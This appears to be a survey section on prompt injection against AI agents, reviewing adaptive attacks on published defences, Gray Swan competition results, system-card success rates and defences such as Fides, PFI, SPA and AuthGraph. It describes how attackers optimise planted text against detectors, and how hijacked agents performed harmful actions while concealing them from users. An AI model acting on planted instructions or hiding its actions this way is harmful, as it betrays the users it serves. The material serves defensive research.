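A detector is a separate, often small, model that checks incoming text and flags anything that resembles an attack. Developers can add one without changing the main model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines a detector with spotlighting. But the detector in AgentDojo's first tests aborted the agent's run whenever it flagged something, and it raised enough false alarms to reduce benign utility significantly.

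Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a defence that had the model choose the tools it would need for the user's task, and give up the rest, before reading any untrusted text. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many users' tasks only required the agent to read something, while the attacks required it to write or send. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. The mail assistant has this problem because it needs `send_message` to do its job.

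### Attackers who adapt

Most of these defences did well in their designers' published tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that these were the wrong tests. A typical test ran a fixed collection of known attacks, many older than the defence, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and revise the planted text until an attack works.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing a method to suit each one. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from a model, and the others to stop prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to propose better texts. The researchers also held an online contest with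 more than 500 participants.

Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences:

| Defence | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| Three of the four detectors | not given here | above 90% |
| PIGuard, the fourth detector | not given here | 71% |

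On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, in all of them.

These percentages do not predict what a stranger with an email account could do to the mail assistant. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and their attack program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The stranger gets no score and may never learn whether the assistant opened his message. Nasr and colleagues justify giving attackers these advantages by arguing that a defence should not count as secure if anyone can defeat it with a day of rented computing. That seems right for a defence that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. If a defence only claims to make attacks more expensive, the cost of an attack matters, and they did not set out to measure that cost. They do accept that detectors can block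 unsophisticated attacks.

Training may have more potential than the result for MetaSecAlign suggests. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout training, and even then only against those kinds of attack. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red resembles this approach. Collecting more examples may not help by itself. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

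### A public competition

The largest of these experiments is a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and sponsored by several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants could see how the agent responded and adjust their text, but did not know which model they were attacking. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

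An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents performed the harmful action more often than attacks succeeded, because their answers did not always meet the second condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the requirements in about half of those.

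The rates also average over beginners and experts, and over first tries and polished attacks. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, looks less secure when measured by scenario. Participants defeated it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A model's resistance to a set of attacks therefore depends heavily on which models those attacks first worked on.

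### Results for models of 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 card, which gives results on a set of attacks from Gray Swan. OpenAI used a different Gray Swan set for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan has launched its own tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its results. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's earlier cards.

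In the table, a rate for several attempts is the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

| Model and setting | Source | Attempts | Attacker | Safeguards around the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | Schneier on Security | 1 | fixed collection | not specified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, same test | Schneier on Security | 15 | fixed collection | not specified | 2.0% |
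| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | Schneier on Security | 15 | fixed collection | not specified | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | OpenAI | 15 | fixed collection | on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same 1,810 attacks | OpenAI | 15 | fixed collection | not specified | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | OpenAI | 1 | automated (GPT-Red) | not specified | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | iAfrica | 15 | not specified | not specified | 2.3% |
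| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | iAfrica | 15 | not specified | not specified | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | VentureBeat | 1 | adaptive | off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | VentureBeat | 1 | adaptive | on | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | VentureBeat | 200 | not specified | off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | VentureBeat | 200 | not specified | on | 57.1% |

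The best models have clearly improved, but the table should not be read as a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so a change in the set of attacks can move a model's result by several points. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from these two different sets. OpenAI also tested Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" and mentions no safeguards for Sol in the comparison, so some of Astra's advantage over Sol may come from the safeguards rather than the model. iAfrica gives no separate injection figure for Claude Opus 5.5 and says only that Anthropic's models came close behind the two leading Gemini models.

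Astra's 0.21% is particularly hard to interpret because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it. Astra's failure rate was about one eighteenth of Sol's on the GPT-Red attacks, but about one third of Sol's on the Gray Swan attacks. The two measures differ, since one counts single attempts and the other counts fifteen, but the gap is what one would expect if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers.

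The success rate also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Safeguards lowered the success rate in every comparison. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. In these tests, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. The reduction was proportionally smaller for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, which may mean that safeguards are less effective against a persistent attacker.

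Some recent tests found no successful attacks, but such results may be a poor guide to how an agent handles new attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where an automatic check replaces requests for the user's approval. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this system, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

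If the 720 runs had been independent random samples of the attacks that users will face, zero successful attacks would have put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the 72 scenarios did not include Rehberger's attack, and repeating them more often would have reduced the statistical error without making the test any more likely to find it.

### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

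$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. At the 0.2% rate measured for Claude Opus 5, that chance would be about 18% over a hundred attempts and about 86% over a thousand.

Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates often grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan test that used strong attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

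This is probably because agents fail more often in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an agent always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other ninety-nine. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen scenario has a 1% chance of success, however often he tries. Against a second agent that has a 1% chance of failing on each independent attempt in every scenario, he would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Both agents have the same average failure rate of 1%, so a test should also report results for repeated attempts.

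Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, because he learns from earlier ones. In the public competition, one template with minor changes accounted for 63 successful submissions across 21 scenarios and nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally defeated, at least half succeeded again. Once an attacker has a text that works on one of these models, his next attempt is therefore far more likely to succeed than the model's average rate of around 1% suggests.

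Attackers can send the same text to many people instead of repeatedly attacking one. If each of 10,000 assistants has a 0.2% chance of obeying a message, the expected number compromised is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Most such messages would compromise about 20 assistants if the outcomes were independent, but if they were strongly linked, most messages would compromise none and an occasional one would compromise a large share.

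### From test results to attacks in use

The probability that a particular user's agent will be compromised this year depends not only on these rates but also on how many people plant instructions, how often agents read them, and what the attackers can gain. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise says that OpenAI's percentages are success rates from test environments, not estimates of the risk of a breach in a deployed product.

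Test attackers often know more than real ones. Participants in the Gray Swan competition saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the competition's success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and say the rates do not measure how often attacks happen. In AgentDojo, guessing the name of the user or the model wrong cut the success rate against GPT-4o from about 46% to about 23%.

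"Upper bound" seems too strong even for single-turn attacks. The rates average over every participant's attempts, so a skilled attacker who tries only his best text could exceed them. The contest also excluded multi-turn attacks. A real attacker may have months to prepare and can choose the most vulnerable product instead of working from an assigned scenario.

The rates are also a poor measure of damage. In one competition scenario, an attack succeeds if the agent marks an important email as read and leaves it out of its summary. Others involve inserting a hidden weakness into a program. Each counts as one success, although the hidden weakness could affect everyone who runs the program.

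Nasr and colleagues note that, even with perfect scenarios, an experiment can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove it robust. The best evidence for a defence is that capable people tried hard to break it and failed. Measuring how often attackers succeed outside the laboratory requires records of incidents in deployed systems.

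## Defence experiments: hiding untrusted text from the model that plans

With training, markers and detectors, a single model still reads outside text and chooses the agent's next action. Two models can divide these jobs so that a successful injection reaches only a model that cannot act. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the planner has the tools but works with names that stand for untrusted content. When a task requires reading the content, the planner passes the question to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

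Hiding every tool result would keep even trusted dates and amounts from the planner. The planner also could not act on the quarantined model's answer, because that would be hidden too. Fides, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides only data that would make the label on its context more restrictive. It also records the format of the quarantined model's answers, so that a policy can treat a yes or no more leniently than free text.

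### How Fides handles a tool result

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its parts. In an email, for example, the sender's address might be trusted while the subject and body are not.
2. Fides compares each label with the label on the planner's context. If a part has a more restrictive label, Fides stores it under a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. The other parts stay readable.
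3. The planner receives the record with names in place of the hidden parts. Nothing untrusted has entered its context, so the context keeps its label.
4. The planner can use a name as an argument in a later call. Fides looks up the stored content and its label, checks the call against the policy, and runs it with the real content.

Two further tools let the planner use a variable's contents. The first, `inspect`, puts them in the planner's context. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the planner may no longer be allowed to make consequential calls. The second, `query_llm`, sends a question and one or more variables to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable.

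The planner can also prescribe the format of the answer. Constrained decoding enforces this format by ruling out, at each step, every token that would not fit. A model that has to answer yes or no therefore cannot produce a sentence.

Restricting the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers limits how much an attacker can tell the planner. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. A choice between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email carries at most about 1.6 bits. Free text has no such limit and can contain a complete instruction. But a short answer can still be false, and an attacker who wrote the email may be able to choose which of the three options the planner sees.

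### Three requests to the mail assistant

Costa and colleagues compare planners on three requests, under a rule that allows a consequential call only if the model based its choice on trusted inputs.

The first two are to forward the three latest emails and to send a summary of them. A basic planner breaks the rule both times, because strangers' text is in its context when it chooses `send_message`. A planner with variables satisfies the rule, because it sends the stored emails, or the quarantined model's summary, without reading them. If it opened the emails with `inspect` to write the summary itself, it would break the rule too.

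The third request is to create a calendar entry if the sender of one of the emails asks for a meeting. For this, the planner needs a yes or no from the quarantined model. Fides stores that answer under a name too, so the planner has to open it with `inspect` before deciding whether to call `set_event`. The planner passes on the meeting details by name without seeing them. Opening the answer violates the strict rule because the answer derives from strangers' text, so this request works only if the operator's policy endorses an untrusted yes or no.

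How much harm a false answer can do depends on who supplies the other details. In a travel task from Costa and colleagues, the user names a hotel and the dates of her stay, and asks the agent to book if the hotel's rating is above 4. The planner read only a yes-or-no answer about the rating, then made the booking. Someone who falsified the rating could cause an unwanted booking but could not change the hotel or the dates. In the calendar task, the outsider also supplies the details.

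### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides in AgentDojo's four simulated environments. The attack text they used, written by somebody who knows which tools the agent has, was the most effective of AgentDojo's standard attacks against GPT-4o. They compared Fides with a basic planner and with a planner that has variables but cannot look inside them, and ran each planner with and without policy checks.

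The attack counts in the table are for GPT-4o, after Costa and colleagues corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand. Utility is the unweighted mean over the four environments without attacks.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Utility, GPT-4o | Utility, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | on | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| Variables only | off | 0 | 47% | 18% |
| Variables only | on | 0 | 46% | 20% |
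| Fides | off | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| Fides | on | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Fides without checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 21. AgentDojo's tool filter, which makes the model give up unneeded tools in advance, did about as well, allowing 20. The 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and then continuing as usual. The planner with variables only could not open such variables, and no attack succeeded against it, even without checks.

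The checks also reduced successful attacks on the basic planner to zero, so once they are in place, hiding text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks. With checks on, Fides's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It was still 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's with GPT-4o, and 23 points lower with o1.

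Fides's advantage over the basic planner varied by environment. With checks on both planners, GPT-4o completed 48% of the Slack tasks with Fides and 20% with the basic planner. In the travel environment, it completed 41% with Fides and 73% with the basic planner. Many travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks. The basic planner could use these tools freely, whereas Fides required the model to handle variables, which GPT-4o often did badly.

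Attacks did not lower the mean utility of Fides with checks, which stayed at 50%, while that of the unprotected basic planner fell from 84% to 72%. When a policy blocks a call, Fides reports this to the planner, which can then continue with the rest of the user's task.

### The 6.3% figure and the limits of a better model

In their introduction, Costa and colleagues report that hiding and revealing information reduces utility by only 6.3%, but they don't name the model. Their later results show that this figure is for o1 with policy checks off. In the same comparison, GPT-4o lost about 24 points. Neither figure measures the utility lost in the secure configuration, because without policy checks the planner can still open untrusted text and act on it.

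Better models can remove only part of this loss in completed tasks, despite the large difference between the two models. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planner has to see untrusted results. Under the tested policies, a perfect model should be able to complete every task where the planner doesn't have to see them, including tasks that need the quarantined model. In total, that is 95% of the workspace tasks, 90% of the travel tasks, 56% of the bank tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks.

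With checks on, o1 completed 65%, 68%, 56% and 54% respectively. A better model could do much better in the first two environments, but o1 was already near the limit in the other two. Many of the remaining bank tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The four limits average about 75%, so even a perfect model would probably score about 9 points below the unprotected agents.

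These limits are approximate, partly because an agent can complete a task by luck. In one bank task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o could see the amounts but not the hidden subject lines. It classified a large payment as suspicious, changed the password and passed AgentDojo's check without reading the relevant text.

Guesswork also seems to explain how the planner with variables only completed 43% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o, although none of them can be done properly without reading hidden text. Costa and colleagues report, for example, that it guessed which hotel had good ratings. With o1 it completed 2%. They write that o1 did well with this planner, but their tables show the opposite. o1 may have completed fewer tasks because it followed its instructions to stop when it needed hidden data, whereas GPT-4o guessed. If so, the GPT-4o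 results overstate how much work an agent can reliably do without seeing the text.

### Examining the zero

AgentDojo's data has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. For example, if an attack used the body of an email, they treated all email bodies as untrusted. They chose this method to get a clear baseline without assuming that certain data, such as a sender's address authenticated by a mail server, could be trusted.

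This is a reasonable way to test whether the checks work, but the defence was set up with advance knowledge of every place where the attacker could write, so no attack could arrive in a field wrongly marked as trusted. The zero is therefore evidence that Fides enforces its policies when the labels are right, but it does not show how often an operator would get them wrong.

By AgentDojo's own scoring, 3 attacks succeeded against Fides with checks, and 20 against the basic planner with checks. Costa and colleagues discounted all of these by hand, and some of their reasons were stronger than others.

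AgentDojo scored some attacks wrongly. One Slack attack tries to make the agent invite an outsider, and AgentDojo counted it as successful when the agent requested the invitation, even though the policy had stopped the call. Other attacks did things the policy allows, such as creating a calendar entry without participants, or sending a Slack message that has no links and contains only what every reader is allowed to know. Costa and colleagues note that an operator could tighten the policy to block these.

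The most debatable exclusion concerns attacks that change only the text of the agent's answer. In one travel attack, the attacker tries to make the agent recommend a particular place. Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent this, because it changes neither the planner's course of action nor who receives confidential data. They say that a policy could restrict answers to trusted text, though this might make the agent much less useful, or that an application could show the user which part of the answer is untrusted. The exclusion is consistent with what they set out to protect, but a traveller who books a bad hotel on the agent's advice is still harmed by the attack.

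False values can also cause harmful actions. Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 tools. For 21 of them, including `send_money`, the policy requires only that the choice of tool be trusted, whatever the labels on the arguments. In the invoice case from Girrens and Wang, the planner could therefore pass the attacker's account number to `send_money` without reading it and without violating any policy. A policy that required trusted arguments would prevent this, but it would also block payment of an honest invoice from the same source.

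Two other parts of the design remain largely untested. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiment because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so it provides no evidence about the one-bit limit. They also used fixed attack texts. This is less of a weakness than it was for detectors, because the policy check uses labels and an attack's wording cannot affect its result. A more skilful text might still corrupt the quarantined model's answers more.

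### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking the user

In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) treat false content as an attack in its own right, which they call data injection. In one example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds one from a fake repository. In another, the user asks for a news summary to send to a friend, and one of the articles is false. The attacker does not need to tell the agent to abandon its task in either example.

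Their system, PFI, divides the agent into a trusted and an untrusted part, each with its own access token, a credential that determines which tools and files it may use. The trusted part has the user's full rights. The untrusted part reads outside text and by default has no tools, but a developer can give it harmless ones such as web search. PFI thus combines hiding with ordinary action limits. If a user asks it to find the date and place of an event and email them to somebody, it proceeds as follows:

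1. The trusted agent searches the web. PFI replaces the address of the page it finds with `#DATA0` and the page's content with `#DATA1`.
2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent for the date and location in `#DATA1`. The answers come back as `#DATA2` and `#DATA3`.
3. The trusted agent proposes an email that contains these names. The untrusted agent has no right to send email, so PFI shows the user the real content, where it came from and how the agent wants to use it.
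4. If the user approves, PFI inserts the content and sends the email.

PFI also asks for the user's approval before the trusted agent reads hidden text as instructions. The user can therefore let the agent follow an installation guide, a kind of task that the tested Fides policies mostly rule out.

Kim and colleagues changed 10 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks so that they relied on data an attacker could manipulate, such as hotel reviews rather than ratings. They also added 97 attacks with false data. In the table of their results, a task counts as attacked if any attack on it succeeded, and an ordinary agent is one without PFI.

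| Model | Tasks attacked, ordinary agent | Tasks attacked, PFI | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0% | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 0% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 0% | 80% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 0% | 65% | 47% |

False content needs separate attention because a model that ignores planted instructions may still rely on false data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planted instructions succeeded in only 12% of tasks, but false data succeeded in 38%.

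PFI's zeros depend on how the user responds to alerts. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI raised an alert, because the user might refuse. By that standard, an agent that asked before every tool call also scored zero. PFI improved on that agent by raising fewer alerts, 144 over the 97 tasks instead of 399, or about 1.5 per task instead of 4.1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the knowledge to judge an alert or may approve it for convenience. If a user approves every alert, the alerts offer no protection against a false account number.

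Kim and colleagues also claim that PFI raises no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action. The event email would trigger an alert even if the date and place were right and the user wanted exactly that message. The number of alerts also depends on which sources count as trusted. In the test, these included every address at the user's company and every website ending in .gov or .edu. Trusting these sources spares the user many alerts, but it also lets an outsider who can post on one of those sites bypass the checks.

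Utility fell by an average of 17 points across the four models. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed but PFI failed. They attributed 76% of these failures to models misusing the names of hidden data or asking the untrusted agent badly framed questions. GPT-4o had similar trouble with the variables in Fides. PFI also took 63% longer on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens, mainly because of the extra calls to the untrusted agent.

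A smaller test used 19 tasks in which an agent worked with files through typed commands. An attacker could write to a shared folder but not to the user's private files. PFI again prevented every attack by the same standard, and completed an average of 66% of the tasks, compared with 83% for the ordinary agent. Kim and colleagues wrote 14 of the tasks themselves. With only 19 tasks, each one accounts for more than 5 percentage points of a model's score.

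### SPA: planning before reading

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, runs its planner once per request and refuses the doubtful payment without asking anyone. The planner writes its plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something to the user, branch, and repeat. Each tool has a minimum level of trust for its inputs. If any argument falls below that level, SPA rejects the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner gets no second attempt, because an attacker might use the reasons for each rejection to shape the next plan.

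SPA also covers agents that keep results from one request to the next. It stores each result as a value, a label and a description, and later planners see only the description. The description gives the result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. The planner writes the part about what the result represents before it can see any tool output.

Suppose the user asks the agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the planner is shown that there is a stored invoice with an account number, and it plans a payment. SPA restores the number with its untrusted label and rejects the plan because the payment tool requires trusted inputs. This would block payment of an honest supplier's invoice as well as an attacker's.

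Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model much newer than those in the Fides and PFI experiments. They ran 949 attacks on AgentDojo, again using the attack text that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools. They also built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 user tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results.

| Test | Configuration | Utility | Attack success rate |
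|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | fixed plan and label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | fixed plan, stored values visible to later planners | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | fixed plan only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | fixed plan and label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On AgentDojo, the label checks eliminated four successful attacks and lowered utility by 24 points. SPA ended about 53% of all runs with checks by rejecting the plan, usually because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted input. On these numbers alone, the checks are not worth the lost utility, because the fixed plan had already stopped nearly all attacks.

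But AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to redirect the agent, which a fixed plan prevents by design. The checks are meant to catch false values that pass through a correct plan, which AgentDojo rarely tests. All four successful attacks came from one bank task, which Costa and colleagues say requires the agent to read a file and schedule a transaction based on it. Girrens and Wang also describe the attack as a weak test of planted text that has no effect until a later request. The small rise from 0.3% to 0.6% when later planners could see stored values is therefore weak evidence that showing them is safe.

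The remaining 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ is probably a scoring error. It corresponds to about two runs, and Girrens and Wang report two travel runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan. A more serious problem is that their main results don't include an ordinary agent using the same model. Newer models resist many planted instructions on their own, so we can't tell how much of the low attack success rate is due to SPA.

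The memory design did better on utility than the checks did. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 95% of the time without label checks and 90% with them. Letting planners see the stored values raised utility by only 3.4 points.

SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools, which a malicious supplier might have written. In this mode, a model invents suitable tools from the user's request, the planner writes a plan that uses them, and the software then looks for installed tools that match. About three quarters of the runs failed at the matching stage, and utility on AgentDojo fell to 14% without label checks and 7% with them.

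SPA's 29% can't be compared fairly with the 50% for Fides with GPT-4o, because the models and the averaging differ. SPA also checks every argument, which the tested version of Fides mostly did not, and this difference in policy probably matters a good deal. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument, so that a payment tool might require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted reference line. They also suggest raising a value's trust level after an explicit check, such as comparing the account number with one the user has already confirmed.

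### Checking where a value came from

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, instead let the agent read everything. In AuthGraph, their system, a separate planner sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down which tool calls it expects and where each important argument should come from. A checker compares this specification with what the agent tries to do. In their example, the user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has put a false flight code in a hotel listing. The agent calls the right booking tool with the false code, but AuthGraph stops the call because the code did not come from the flight search.

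With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while utility fell from 79% to 76%. Wang and colleagues also ran CaMeL, a design in which the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, and its utility was 53%. On AgentDyn, the newer test in which an agent has to plan as it goes, CaMeL completed none of the tasks. AuthGraph completed 51%, with 2% of attacks succeeding, while an undefended agent completed 53%. When a task depends on what the agent reads, AuthGraph can extend its specification during the run, but only within a list of tools chosen in advance.

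AuthGraph gives up the firm separation that makes the other designs attractive. Its checker first looks for an exact match between a value and its permitted source, but relies on a language model's judgement when it finds none. The results come from the benchmarks' own attacks, and an attacker who studied the checker might do better. Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks that only change the agent's answer and attacks that corrupt a value's permitted source. If a user asked the agent to pay an invoice containing a false account number, the number would therefore pass the check, because the invoice is its permitted source.

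## Defence experiments: keeping confidential data out of the agent's context

Besides hiding untrusted text from the planner to protect the agent's decisions, a system can hide private data from the agent so that the agent cannot reveal it.

The alternative is to give the model the data and tell it what to keep private. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is harder than refusing to give out a bomb recipe. A model can refuse the recipe in every situation, but whether it should share personal data depends on the situation. For example, an assistant should give a user's medical history to her doctor's office but not to a restaurant. An outsider who wants the history therefore only has to convince the model that sharing is right in this situation, and the model learns about the situation partly from him.

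Checking the model's output is also weaker than withholding the data. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that stops a model from copying passages out of documents. The guard reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but by adapting the questions, an attacker recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B with three queries.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed 118 papers on protecting document collections. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text and 33% of those that measured leaked personal identifiers, but in 4% of those that measured blocked access. The first two groups contain 14 papers, and few studies of any kind used adaptive attackers, so some of the difference may come from weaker tests.

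### Filtering records by the user's rights

Many agents get documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection and adds the best matches to the model's context. If the search covers the whole collection, it can return documents that the user is not allowed to open.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a claims officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. It compares three ways to enforce this:

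- The database stores access rights with each passage and applies them during the search. Most databases support this, but a change of policy can mean updating a great many passages.
- The operator keeps the most sensitive material in a separate store. This isolates it well but leads to duplication.
- The software searches everything and drops forbidden passages before the model receives the results. This is the easiest to build, but if the filter fails, nothing else keeps the passage from the model.

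*Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that the order of search results can also reveal something about documents the user may not read, if the software uses those documents in the ranking. Its design therefore checks permissions, using only labels and relations, before it fetches any content.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested such checks on memories that an agent keeps between conversations. An unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. Two other designs checked permissions before ranking the items, and they put no forbidden items into 200,000 contexts. They also found more of the permitted evidence than the unrestricted search did, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places among the top results.

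Filtering after the search let no confidential data through either, and it kept just as much permitted evidence. But the test was easy, because the filter could examine 20 items and there were too few distracting items to fill all 20 places. The case for filtering early therefore depends on what happens when a late filter fails or runs out of results, which this experiment did not test.

Ordinary code can enforce access rights that a company has already recorded. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model for this instead and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which the paper describes as too low for deployment.

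Querying a database requires finer access checks than retrieving documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks, outside the language model, on the person or company in the question, the business area, and the individual fields. These checks should run before the agent asks the user to choose between possible matches. Otherwise, an agent that asks which of two customers named Mercer the user means could reveal a customer the user should not know about.

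For agents that use a web browser, *AC4A* hides parts of a page before the agent sees it. A configuration file links parts of the page to permissions, and anything the file does not mention stays visible. This keeps menus and headings usable, but an omission in the file can expose private data.

Filtering by access rights still gives the agent everything the user may read. That can include documents with planted instructions, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, and far more private data than the task requires.

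### Selecting only the data a task needs

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and disclosing no more data than a stated purpose requires. *Agents That Know Too Much* credits Hippocratic databases with first building this principle into a data system, by attaching a purpose and the owner's consent to the data and enforcing both at each access. With an agent, the user usually states the purpose in a sentence, so some component has to work out which data that purpose requires.

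AirGapAgent is an early design for this, and it works as follows:

1. The user describes a task, such as booking a table at a restaurant.
2. A language model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's data and selects what is appropriate to share.
3. A second model talks to the restaurant and has only the selected data.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the agent can refer the request to the user.

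Nothing the restaurant writes reaches the minimiser. A dishonest restaurant can still deceive the second model, but can extract only what the minimiser selected.

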